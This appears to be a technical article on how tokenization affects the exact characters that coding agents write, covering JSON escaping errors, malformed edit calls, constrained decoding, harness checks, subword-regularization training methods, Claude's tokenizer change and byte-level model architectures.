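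Whether a mistake produces an error depends on its position. If the model leaves out one backslash before a quotation mark, the JSON string ends too early and the harness rejects the call. If it writes three backslashes before `new` instead of four, the program runs without an error but prints `"C:ew"`. With two, the program also runs without an error, but it prints a line break between `"C:` and `ew"`.

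Tokenization could plausibly contribute here. Under the GPT-4 pattern, the colon and the four backslashes after it form one piece, so a single token may contain several backslashes. The model must have learned how many the token contains, as with a token that contains several tabs. It also can't copy the source code's tokens, because the JSON version needs different ones. But a byte-level model would still have to produce the right number of backslashes for each layer of escaping.

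Regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, also use backslashes, and each one must be doubled in JSON. The pattern `a\.log`, which matches only the name `a.log`, becomes `a\\.log`. If the model leaves out one backslash, the JSON is invalid and a strict parser rejects it. If it leaves out both, the dot matches any character, and a command that deletes the matching files would also delete `a-log`.

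Extra backslashes also cause errors. In JSON, `\u2019` stands for the curly apostrophe. If a second backslash is added in front, the file will contain the six characters `\u2019` instead of the apostrophe.

### Measured errors in escaping

The best measurements concern line breaks. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared models' performance when they wrote tool calls in JSON and when they wrote Python scripts to make the calls. Of 14 models, 11 did at least as well with scripts. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 19.7 to 26.9 percentage points lower with scripts because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed real line breaks. Python rejects such a script. On tasks that required a chain of calls, GPT-4.1 scored 98.1% with JSON and 40.4% with scripts.

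The prompt had told the models to use real line breaks. Patel and colleagues call the failure a capability gap but do not identify its cause. The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, since GPT-5-nano did not make this mistake and presumably has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. The models that failed may have learned to escape line breaks one extra time.

Gemini models made the opposite mistake in *TraceCoder* (2026), a system that generates and repairs code. They frequently put real line breaks and tabs inside JSON strings, where JSON requires `\n` and `\t`. A more tolerant parser reduced the share of iterations in which a fix failed from about 50% to about 15%. In the recovered cases, the answer was usable apart from its escaping.

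Quotation marks cause similar problems. rpvitruvix (2025) reported that Claude sometimes left them unescaped inside JSON strings, which broke parsing, but gave no rate. In *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), 16% of Llama-3's answers were not valid JSON because of extra quotation marks, missing commas or unclosed braces. The rate fell to 2% after the researchers put every example answer in a marked code block and asked for valid JSON only. Most of these errors could therefore be avoided without changing the tokenizer.

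Escaping is harder when one format is nested inside another. *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (2025) reports that escape characters were a significant issue in a system whose model writes database queries inside JSON. Trying several decoders and retrying each query up to three times reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Less Is More* (2026), a report on small models running on phones, describes answers that the JSON parser rejected because they contained invalid UTF-8. The report suggests that a token boundary had fallen inside a character. This can happen with byte-level tokenizers, but it doesn't explain the report's example, in which a replacement symbol appears in the middle of the word "gato". Each letter in "gato" is a single byte, so a token boundary couldn't have split one. The model or the decoder must have added a stray byte.

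All of these errors cause visible failures, which is probably why developers were able to count them. There seem to be no published rates for silent escaping errors, wrong regular expressions or look-alike characters in agents' commands. Some benchmarks could not provide these rates. For example, Patel and colleagues' scoring program removes punctuation and lowercases everything before comparing a call with the correct one, so it would count a path with the wrong apostrophe as correct.

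### Malformed edits with correct text

A failed tool call can look like a character error even when every character of the replacement text is right. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher investigates invented fields that made the harness Pi reject otherwise correct edits. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added an extra field, such as `requireUnique`, `in_file` or `oldText2`.

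When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 produced malformed calls about 20% of the time. He could not reproduce the failure with a fresh request to edit a file, and older Claude models did not show it.

The invented field appears just after the model finishes a long escaped string, where it must write either a closing brace or a comma. Ronacher suspects the error comes from Anthropic training these models in Claude Code or something similar, rather than from the escaping. Claude Code's edit tool has different field names and one optional field, and the harness silently ignores fields it does not recognize. A call with an extra field therefore still completes the task, so training does little to discourage it. In Pi's format, the model may then tend to add an optional field without having learned a name for it.

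This is a hypothesis, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its models. The newer models may also use a different tokenizer, since Anthropic's token counts changed with Opus 4.7, so the timing doesn't rule out tokenization as the cause. But a model that had trouble with spelling would be more likely to misspell field names than to produce dozens of different well-formed ones. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation also halved the failure rate, which suggests that the context matters more than the characters.

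The failures stopped in Ronacher's runs when he turned on Anthropic's strict mode. He presumes this mode prevents the model from writing any field the tool does not define. Claude Code doesn't use it, possibly because Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding checks each token before the model writes it. Let x be the text so far, V the vocabulary and L the set of all texts that the grammar allows. The permitted tokens are

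A(x) = {t ∈ V : some text in L begins with x followed by t}.

The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), for t in A(x), where the sum runs over all u in A(x).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to a closing brace and 20% to a comma. If the tool allows no more fields, the software removes the comma, and the brace's probability rises to 100%.

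Tokens do not always match single grammatical units, which makes this harder. For example, a closing quotation mark and a comma may form the single token `",`. The quotation mark is fine at the end of `newText`, but the comma commits the model to another field, so the software must block the whole token. A token that begins in the middle of a name may also finish the name and add several symbols.

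Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *SynCode*, present a method for such tokens. They give the example of a model that has written the Python text `def is` and considers the token `_prime():`. SynCode proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a lexer on the text so far and separates the part that can no longer change, `def`, from the remainder, `is`. By itself, `is` is a reserved word in Python, but more letters can turn it into a name.
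2. A parser lists which grammatical units may come after `def`. One possible sequence is a name, an opening bracket and a closing bracket.
3. SynCode joins the remainder to the candidate token, which gives `is_prime():`, and checks whether the result fits one of the sequences. Here it does, so the token remains available.

Checking the whole vocabulary this way at every step would be slow, so SynCode prepares a table in advance. Each kind of grammatical unit has a small state machine that reads one character at a time, and the table lists which tokens could still lead to valid text from each state. During generation, SynCode only has to look up the states and combine the results. Preparing the table takes up to ten minutes for each combination of grammar and tokenizer.

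Ugare and colleagues prove that SynCode never blocks a valid token. A cruder filter might permit only tokens that lie within one grammatical unit, which would force the model to write `_prime`, `(`, `)` and `:` separately. The text would be the same, but the token sequence might be non-canonical and rare in the model's training data.

SynCode is guaranteed to block every invalid token only if it looks ahead by more grammatical units than the longest token has characters. In practice it looks ahead by one or two units, so after `def is` it would allow the token `_prime())`, because the beginning of the token fits, even though no valid function definition starts with `def is_prime())`.

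SynCode still worked well on the small models that Ugare and colleagues tested. With it, Llama-2-7B and Gemma2-2B made no syntax errors in JSON. In Python and Go, it removed 96.07% of the syntax errors. The rest occurred because the model reached the length limit before finishing the program, which SynCode cannot prevent. The method needs a score for every token, so outside developers can't use it with closed models and have to rely on what the provider offers.

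Valid syntax can still contain the wrong character. `Person’s Directory` and `Person's Directory` are both valid JSON strings, and `C:\new` is also valid when written with too few backslashes. SynCode doesn't check meaning, such as whether a program defines a variable before using it.

A stricter schema would help in some cases, because constrained decoding can limit a field to a fixed list of values. A harness could list the existing folders and block all others. That should prevent the duplicate folder in Cursor, unless software straightens the apostrophe after the model writes it. This list would not help when the agent has to create a new name, and a large project might have too many folders to list.

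### Checks before and after an action

A harness can compare an agent's action with what the agent intended, either before or after the action runs. Each kind of check catches only some errors.

| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing paths after writing | A new file or folder beside the intended one | Wrong text in the right file |
| Passing arguments without a shell | Misread spaces, apostrophes and wildcards | A wrong character in the argument itself |
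| Inspecting bytes | Look-alike and invisible characters | Correct characters in the wrong place |
| Dry run | A command that affects too many files | A wrong path that looks right |
| Tests | Wrong names in code that the tests run | Comments, text and files that no test uses |

Listing only the new folder would not have revealed the Cursor fault, because the file was there. The agent would have had to list the parent folder, notice two nearly identical names and realize that one was new. A program can do this more reliably by recording which paths exist before the call and reporting any that the call adds.

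Passing arguments without a shell means giving the operating system a list instead of one line of text. For the `rm` command with a mistaken space before the asterisk, the list is `["rm", "-r", "build/", "*"]`. No shell expands the asterisk, so `rm` looks for a file named `*` and normally reports that none exists. It still deletes the whole `build` folder, because the space in the model's command made `build/` a separate argument. Passing a list would also have avoided Cursor's faulty PowerShell script, but not the duplicate folder.

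Inspecting a path's bytes shows which apostrophe it contains. The agent needs to compare those bytes with a trustworthy original, such as the folder name the operating system returns. If the agent types the expected name itself, it may repeat the same substitution.

A dry-run option prints a command's planned changes without making them, but not every command has one. A file system can provide something similar for all commands by holding back changes until the user accepts them. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested such a system, YoloFS, on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Agents corrected themselves in 8 tasks, and users could still review the changes in all 11. However, a user can still approve a path with the wrong apostrophe, and a file system cannot hold back a message already sent over the network.

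A language model can also review each result. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes such a check for tools that report success but return text like "Service under maintenance". It would probably not have helped in the Cursor case, where the response looked normal. Asking the agent to be careful may not help either. Kraishan prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result, and detection did not improve, with or without reasoning. However, Kraishan cites an earlier study in which a short warning helped.

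Tests are the most common check on code, but agents often write their own. If an agent misspells a function name in both the program and its test, the test passes. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, found that agents stop when their own tests pass, although this is weak evidence that the benchmark's hidden tests will pass. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

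Hidden tests can catch a misspelled function name if they call the function by its correct name. In FeatureArc, 228 of the 1,304 failed stages failed because the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. Mismatched interfaces, including missing names and wrong types, accounted for 61.4% of these 228 failures. Some of the missing names could be misspellings, but a correctly spelled name that differed from the one in the tests would have caused the same error.

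## Changing the tokenizer or the training while keeping tokens

Checks in the harness can catch a wrong character after the model has written it. Token healing, constrained decoding and GlitchPatch act earlier, but they also leave the trained model unchanged. Developers who train models can change what a model learns about its tokens by varying how the tokenizer splits the training text, adding spelling information to the token vectors, or building a different vocabulary.

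### Random splits during training

Ordinary training uses only the canonical tokenization of each text. If the encoder sometimes splits the same text differently, for example `();` into `()` and `;`, the model can learn that the token sequences are equivalent.

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, introduced a simple way to do this for machine translation. Their method uses the normal vocabulary and merge list but skips some merges at random:

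1. Split the text into single characters.
2. List every merge that currently fits.
3. Remove each merge from the list with probability p, usually 0.1.
4. Apply the highest-priority merge left on the list and return to step 2. If the list is empty, stop.

For `();` in the toy vocabulary, only the merge that creates `()` applies at first. The encoder has a 10% chance of dropping it and stopping with three tokens. Otherwise it creates `()` and has a 10% chance of dropping the next merge. The model therefore receives `();` 81% of the time, `()` `;` 9% of the time, and `(` `)` `;` 10% of the time. If p is zero, this is ordinary BPE, and if p is one, every character is a separate token. After training, the encoder uses all merges again.

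BPE-dropout improved translation by up to about 2.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, but made the training text about 25% longer in tokens. The benefit shrank as the data grew. With 250,000 sentence pairs from English to French, the score rose from 26.94 to 28.40. With 16 million pairs, it rose from 34.37 to 34.82 when only the English side had random splits, and fell to 33.66 when both sides had them.

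That last result may be a warning for coding models. A translation model can read random splits and still write normal tokens, but a model trained to continue text learns to write the same tokens it reads. Provilkov and colleagues found that their translations did not use more tokens, and attributed this partly to a search procedure that favours common tokens. Coding agents usually sample their output instead, so they might write more non-canonical tokens after training on random splits.

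*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai et al., 2024) later tested large language models on typos and changes in text format. It found that larger models were less affected and that BPE-dropout further reduced the problem.

### StochasTok

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reverses the procedure. It encodes the text normally, then picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, if such a pair exists. In the toy vocabulary, `();` can only be split into `()` and `;`, because there is no token `);`. A later step may split `()` further.

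The number of split attempts is a fixed share of the text's length in tokens, by default a tenth. A text of 1,000 tokens gets 100 attempts and can grow to at most 1,100 tokens, so it grows less than with BPE-dropout. The method also doesn't need the merge list, and developers can encode a corpus once and add the splits afterwards.

Sims and colleagues criticize BPE-dropout because its splits depend on the length of the text, which follows from step 4. In a short piece, dropping the only available merge ends the procedure. In a longer piece, the procedure continues with other merges, and the dropped merge can still be applied later. They also object that BPE-dropout can produce tokens missing from the vocabulary. That matters less for tokenizers that keep intermediate tokens such as `rastructure`, and Provilkov and colleagues saw no difference in quality when they added the missing tokens.

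The main experiment compared models with 50 million parameters, trained on web text using normal tokens, BPE-dropout or StochasTok. Each model then received the same further training, with normal tokens, on multiple-choice questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. The StochasTok model quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on these questions. The model trained only on normal tokens never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model scored between the two. Scores on general language benchmarks did not drop.

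The researchers trained the model on parts of words no longer than half the answer and tested it on longer parts, to check that it had learned more than the training questions. It still answered almost perfectly. A model with 275 million parameters showed a similar benefit.

Addition gave an even clearer result. GPT-4o's tokenizer assigns 2, 20, 200 and 201 the unrelated IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667, so a model has to learn from examples how they are related. A small model trained on sums with StochasTok reached near-perfect accuracy, even when the test questions used normal tokens or single characters. A model trained on single characters did equally well on single-character questions but scored almost zero with any other tokens.

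Developers can also apply StochasTok to a finished model. After 30,000 training steps with normal tokens, 2,000 more with random splits were enough for the 50-million-parameter model to learn the word questions almost perfectly. Using normal tokens for those 2,000 steps did not have this effect. The method also helped GPT-2, though less completely.

StochasTok seems well suited to copying a name into a place where the name needs different tokens, because random splits teach a model which token sequences spell the same text. However, Sims and colleagues tested only English words and sums, and leave coding to future work. They also trained their models on each type of question, so the experiments show that random splits make it easier for a model to learn to use spelling, but don't test whether it would do so unprompted while editing a file.

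### Token vectors that contain the spelling

Rabe and colleagues' spelling bee embeddings give the model the spelling directly. Besides the usual table of token vectors, the model gets a second table with one vector for each of the 256 possible bytes, and Rabe and colleagues combine the two:

e_chars(t) = (1/α) · Σ R(e(bᵢ), i), for i from 1 to 16

e_bee(t) = (e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)) / 2

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary vector for token t, bᵢ is the token's i-th byte, and e(bᵢ) is that byte's vector. R rotates each byte's vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so "on" and "no" produce different sums. The constant α scales the spelling part to about the same length as the ordinary vector.

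With this method, the vectors for `()` and `();` both contain the vectors for `(` in first position and `)` in second, so the model doesn't have to learn from data that the two tokens are similar. The byte table adds only about 393,000 parameters to the largest model tested, which has 918 million.

The method uses only the first 16 bytes of each token, which covers most words but could be too short for code. If a vocabulary has one token for 20 spaces and another for 24, the spelling parts of their vectors are identical. The method also changes only the input vectors, so when the model writes, it still selects tokens using an output table that contains no spelling information.

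Across models of about 40 to 800 million parameters (not counting the token table in the largest), the improvement was equivalent to about 8% more computation. For one smaller model, the advantage grew from 9.8% with the usual amount of data to 12.5% with ten times as much.

The gains on spelling tasks were uneven. Letter counting improved, as described earlier, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could reverse any words. Both usually wrote the word forwards, so the model did not learn to rearrange letters even when it had them available.

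The researchers ran ablations, removing or altering parts of the method, and the results raise doubts about the reason for the general improvement. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Version | Test loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal token vectors | 2.912 | n/a |
| Spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 | 0.015 |
| Without the positions of the characters | 2.899 | 0.013 |
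| With the spelling of a random other token | 2.901 | 0.011 |
| With the first character only | 2.907 | 0.005 |
| With one extra vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 | 0 |
| Spelling alone, without the normal vector | 2.915 | −0.003 |

Random spellings improved test loss by almost three-quarters as much as correct ones, and by more than a correct first letter did, so most of the improvement doesn't come from knowing how tokens are spelled. Perhaps building each vector partly from 256 frequently trained ones helps the model learn even when the spellings are wrong. The gain in counting is better evidence that knowing the spelling helps, but Rabe and colleagues report only test loss for random spellings.

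The models were too weak to show any effect on programming. Their HumanEval score rose from 0.61% to 1.22%, or from one solved task to two. Rabe and colleagues have not tried adding the method to an already trained model, so for now a developer would have to train a new model to use the method.

### Grammar rules as tokens

Another approach is to change the vocabulary so that it follows the structure of code. *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with GrammarCoder, a pair of models with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. A parser turns a Python program into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program fit together. The encoder goes through the tree from the top and writes one token for each grammar rule, such as the rule that a function's parameters consist of a name. Names and text strings still use ordinary BPE tokens. GrammarCoder writes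 a program as a sequence of these tokens, and software converts the tree they represent back into code.

Earlier work had shown that representing code as grammar rules prevents syntax errors in small models. But models with more than a billion parameters rarely make such errors, so it was unclear whether grammar rules would still help. Liang and colleagues continued training two existing models on about 10 billion tokens of Python, once with ordinary tokens and once with grammar rules.

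| Starting model | Version | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 34.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | More training, ordinary tokens | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | More training, grammar rules | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 37.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | More training, ordinary tokens | 50.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | More training, grammar rules | 63.4 | 64.8 |

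MBPP is a set of short Python problems, 500 of which are for testing. The grammar version of DeepSeek-Coder solved 32 more of HumanEval's 164 tasks than the version with ordinary tokens. Fewer syntax errors cannot explain such large gains, because the models with ordinary tokens made fewer than three such errors.

Liang and colleagues propose that representing code as grammar rules makes small but important differences between programs more visible. In one example, a programmer forgot a pair of brackets, so the program did its arithmetic in the wrong order. Adding the brackets changes two ordinary tokens but six tokens in the grammar version, because it changes the shape of the syntax tree. Across pairs of wrong and corrected programs, the average number of changes was 14.33 with ordinary tokens and 27.43 with grammar rules.

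This explanation is plausible but not well established. A representation that needs more tokens for the same program would also tend to show more changes. After the models were trained to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, GrammarCoder-1.3B reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.30, compared with 67.06 for the original DeepSeek-Coder. However, GrammarCoder had also trained on the additional Python code. The comparison leaves out the version that had the same training with ordinary tokens, so it can't separate the effect of grammar from that of more data.

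The study also doesn't show that moving BPE's boundaries to match the grammar would bring similar gains, because GrammarCoder writes a tree instead of text, a much bigger change than the grammar-aligned tokenizer that TokDrift recommends.

With this method, `f()` and `f( )` should produce the same tokens because optional spacing doesn't affect a grammar rule. The flips that TokDrift found for spacing should then disappear, though names could still split in different ways. An agent would probably need ordinary tokens as well, because exact-match edits depend on the original spacing, and a Python parser can't build a tree from the unfinished code, error messages and shell output that an agent also reads.

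### Smaller and larger pieces

Less drastic changes to the vocabulary make its tokens smaller or larger. The best case for smaller, or at least more regular, tokens is digits. Llama 3.1's accuracy at addition almost doubled when an experimenter grouped the digits from the right. For punctuation, the evidence favours larger tokens, at least in older models. *CodeBPE* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2023) compared tokenizers for source code and found that joining neighbouring punctuation marks into single tokens shortened tokenized programs by 17% without making the models worse at their tasks. Other tokenizer choices improved results by 0.5% to 2%, but sometimes made sequences longer.

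Two methods from 2025 let tokens cross the boundaries set by pre-tokenization. SuperBPE first learns ordinary tokens, then allows merges across spaces, so a common phrase can become one token. Boundless BPE merges neighbouring pre-tokenized pieces once each is a single token. In code, these methods could turn a frequent sequence like `public static void` into one token.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words, scored an average of 4.0 points higher on 30 benchmarks than one trained with ordinary BPE, and needed 27% less computation to run. This is evidence against the idea that smaller tokens are generally better. However, larger tokens hide more characters from the model. If it reads `public static void` as one token, it must learn the spelling and both spaces from other data.

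Smaller tokens make sequences longer. If the average token shrinks from four characters to two, a file takes twice as many tokens, and attention involves about four times as many pairs of positions. But each token has fewer characters for the model to learn, and a name is more likely to split into the same pieces wherever it occurs. CUTE's results on random strings suggest that shorter tokens help with character tasks.

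Short token sequences are particularly useful for coding agents because they delay when the harness replaces exact text with a summary. A vocabulary of smaller tokens makes sequences longer, so it could make a model better at copying characters but leave it with less original text to copy from.

### What researchers have tested

None of the studies here tested its method in an agent that edits files.

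| Method | Largest model trained | Tasks tested | Applied to an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE-dropout (2019 study) | A small translation model | Translation | No |
| StochasTok | 275 million parameters | English words, addition | Yes |
| Spelling bee embeddings | 918 million | General benchmarks, English spelling | No |
| Grammar rules | 1.5 billion | Short Python tasks | Yes |
| SuperBPE | 8 billion | General benchmarks | No |

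Only the grammar study gives useful results on code, and its task, writing a short function from a description, involves little copying. A more relevant test would train two versions of one model, with and without the remedy, and count how often each miscopies a passage when making an exact-match edit. StochasTok would be the easiest remedy to test because it doesn't need a new vocabulary or a new model.

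### Claude's change of tokenizer

Anthropic has changed the tokenizer of models that many coding agents use, and the new one splits text into smaller pieces. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 post by Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, compared Claude and GPT token counts on identical files. Playcode counted Claude's tokens with Anthropic's counting service and checked OpenAI's published tokenizer against the token usage reported for three GPT-5 models.

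| Text | Old Claude tokenizer | New Claude tokenizer | Increase (%) | Characters per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 476 | 636 | 34 | 3.3 |
| TypeScript | 898 | 1,178 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Rust | 1,019 | 1,312 | 29 | 2.2 |
| JSON tool description | 2,631 | 3,306 | 26 | 3.0 |
| Python | 831 | 1,022 | 23 | 2.2 |
| JavaScript | 659 | 794 | 20 | 2.4 |
| HTML | 1,131 | 1,302 | 15 | 2.5 |

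OpenAI's tokenizer used 681 tokens for the TypeScript file, or 4.2 characters per token. The old Claude tokenizer already used 32% more tokens than OpenAI's, so the new one accounts for only part of the difference. The comparison used only one file of each kind, so the percentages may differ for other code. The token count rose more for English prose than for any of the code files, which suggests that the change was not specific to programming.

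The new tokenizer first appeared in Claude Opus 4.7. In the launch announcement, Anthropic says that it "improves how the model processes text" and describes the larger number of tokens as the tradeoff. In a later migration guide, Anthropic adds that the tokenizer "contributes to improved performance on a wide range of tasks" and that later Opus models up to Opus 5 also use it. Anthropic reports that token counts are about 30% higher for Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6 but gives no reason. In these statements, Anthropic doesn't mention spelling, copying or exact edits, or give a result for the tokenizer alone.

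Anthropic announced at launch that the new tokenizer would likely increase token counts by up to 35%, although Playcode calls the change a "stealth hike" because the price per token stayed the same for Opus. For some texts, the increase exceeds 35%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the Opus 4.7 system prompt took 5,039 tokens with the old tokenizer and 7,335 with the new one, an increase of 46%.

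The effect on bills is smaller and less uniform than the token counts suggest. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Costs rose 12% to 27% for usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except on short prompts. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic lowered the price of a million input tokens from $3 to $2, so the same text costs about 13% less to send even though it takes 30% more tokens. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 on an internal coding test, though that result reflects all the differences between the two models.

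Anthropic's migration guide warns developers to leave more room in token budgets, including the thresholds at which a harness shortens the conversation. A limit of one million tokens holds about 23% less text if the same text takes 30% more tokens.

Comparing Claude models before and after the tokenizer change cannot show how the tokenizer affected accuracy on exact characters, because Anthropic changed the models' training too. Software changes can also affect whether edits succeed. According to the migration guide, Claude models since version 4.5 keep line breaks at the end of text in tool calls, while earlier models dropped them. An exact-match edit could therefore start to succeed or fail without any change in how well the model reads tokens.

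The new tokenizer did not end the complaints about curly apostrophes, as one would expect if the cause is a learned habit.

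## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Random splits and spelling vectors help a model learn what its tokens contain. A byte-level model doesn't have to learn this, because its units are the 256 byte values plus a few control markers. A plain byte-level model always reads `();` as the three numbers 40, 41 and 59, whether it stands alone or follows a name. Each text also has exactly one encoding, so there are no non-canonical sequences, and re-encoding an answer always produces the same sequence.

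Researchers have worked on byte-level models for years, but all leading language models still used subword tokens at the end of 2025, as *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) notes. One reason is cost.

### The cost of longer sequences

If tokens average four bytes, a 40,000-byte source file has 10,000 positions as tokens and 40,000 as bytes. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer does two kinds of work at a position. It multiplies the position's vector by the layer's parameters, of which there are about 12D² in a layer of width D. It also compares the position with the earlier ones and combines their vectors, which takes about 2D multiplications for each earlier position. For one layer with a width of 4,096, this gives:

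| | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Multiplications per position: parameters | 201 million | 201 million |
| Multiplications per position: attention (average) | 41 million | 164 million |
| Multiplications for the whole file | 2.4 trillion | 14.6 trillion |

Attention takes sixteen times as much computation, but total computation is only about six times as high. That total increase is close to fourfold for a short text and approaches sixteenfold for a very long one. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer* that the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, dominate the computation in large models. Making attention more efficient would therefore not be enough.

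When writing, a model has to finish one unit before it can start the next, so an edit of 400 bytes takes about 100 steps with tokens and 400 with bytes. With bytes, the model also has to keep the vectors of four times as many positions in memory.

### Plain byte models

The simplest design feeds bytes into an ordinary network, as ByT5 (2022) did with a transformer. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, ByT5 handled noisy text better than token models and was competitive with them on a quarter of the data, but it needed a lot of computation. MambaByte (2024) replaced attention with a fixed-size memory, so the work per byte no longer grows with the length of the text. It still takes one full step for every byte.

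To compare such models with token models, researchers use bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(uᵢ)

Here n is the number of bytes in the text, and p(uᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th unit, which may be a byte or a token. Fewer bits per byte is better. For example, a four-byte token with a probability of 1/16 takes four bits to encode, or one bit per byte.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a version of MambaByte and a token-based transformer with the same data and the same computation per byte. This limited MambaByte to 190 million parameters, while the transformer had 760 million. The transformer reached 0.756 bits per byte and averaged 53.3% on seven general benchmarks, while MambaByte reached 0.845 and 44.3%. A plain transformer that read bytes did no better than MambaByte.

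### Patches that start where the next byte is uncertain

Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) avoids running the whole network on every byte. A small encoder reads the bytes and combines them into patches, a large transformer processes one vector per patch, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. The large transformer performs most of the computation, so the total amount depends largely on the average patch length.

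A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters determines where patches begin. At each position, it calculates H(xᵢ), the entropy of the next byte given the bytes before it. GlitchMiner uses the same measure of uncertainty, but this model calculates it over the 256 byte values.

In one version of the rule, a new patch starts at xᵢ if H(xᵢ) is above a fixed threshold. In the other, it starts if the entropy has risen by more than a certain amount since the previous byte, H(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ₋₁) > θ. These are invented entropies for a common line of Python:

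| Byte | s | e | l | f | . | n | a | m | e | ␣ | = | ␣ | n | a | m | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a fixed threshold of 2 bits, the patches are `self.`, `n` and `ame␣=␣name`. If the entropy has to rise by more than 1 bit, they are `self.`, `name␣=␣` and `name`. Neither result follows Python's grammar closely. But a patch has no ID number, and the encoder builds the patch's vector from its bytes every time, so the model does not have to learn the spelling of `ame␣=␣name` from other data.

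The rule also avoids the prompt-boundary problem. Unlike BPE token boundaries, patch boundaries depend only on earlier bytes, so the patches of an unfinished `http:` stay the same when `//` follows.

Patches also have drawbacks. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it is split into longer patches and gets less computation. Pagnoni and colleagues saw this in multiple-choice questions, so for their largest model they reset the small model's context at each line break. The encoder and decoder also look back over only 512 bytes. To copy a line from the top of a long file, BLT therefore has to carry the exact characters through its patch vectors, much as a subword model does through its token vectors.

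### Boundaries learned during training

Hwang and colleagues' H-Net has the same three parts but no separate model for the boundaries. It compares each byte with the one before it, using vectors from its encoder:

pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

The vectors q and k are learned transformations of the encoder's output, and cos is their cosine similarity. A new chunk (H-Net's name for a patch) starts at byte t if pₜ is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the transformations together with the rest of the network, so boundaries tend to fall where they help prediction.

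A yes-or-no decision is hard to train, because a slight change in pₜ usually changes nothing. H-Net therefore blends uncertain chunks with their predecessors:

z̄ₜ = Pₜ · ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) · z̄ₜ₋₁

Here ẑₜ is the main network's output for a chunk and Pₜ is the probability of its boundary. A chunk with a boundary probability of 0.5 gets half its content from earlier chunks, and a small change in that probability now has a small effect on the prediction. Without this step, chunk lengths fluctuated severely during training.

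The network could still start a chunk at every byte, which would give it the most computation. A second training objective discourages this:

L = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1) · F · G + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average of pₜ, and N is the desired chunk length. For N = 6, the objective equals 1 if F and G are both 1/6, and 6 if every byte starts a chunk with certainty. The objective is only a soft limit. With N = 6, English chunks averaged 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 of the GPT-2 tokenizer.

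H-Net's main network can itself be another H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger chunks. This two-stage version did best. At the larger of two sizes, it averaged 58.2% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a token-based transformer that used the same amount of computation. Its first stage placed most boundaries at spaces and the beginnings of words, and its second sometimes joined a phrase like "such as" into one chunk.

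In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) change N during training. They keep it at 5 for the first 60% of the steps and then raise it to 6.5, so the network first learns with shorter chunks. They report that models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained more steadily and had better final results than with a fixed N.

### Equal size or equal computation

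*Byte Language Models*, from October 2026, returns to the plain design without patches and examines whether the extra computation is useful. Three-quarters of the network's layers replace attention with a substitute that needs less computation, and each byte's vector includes information about the five to eight bytes ending at that byte. For the first 30% of training, the model reads four bytes at a time by averaging their vectors, and predicts which four come next but not their order. It therefore sees 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text for the same number of training positions.

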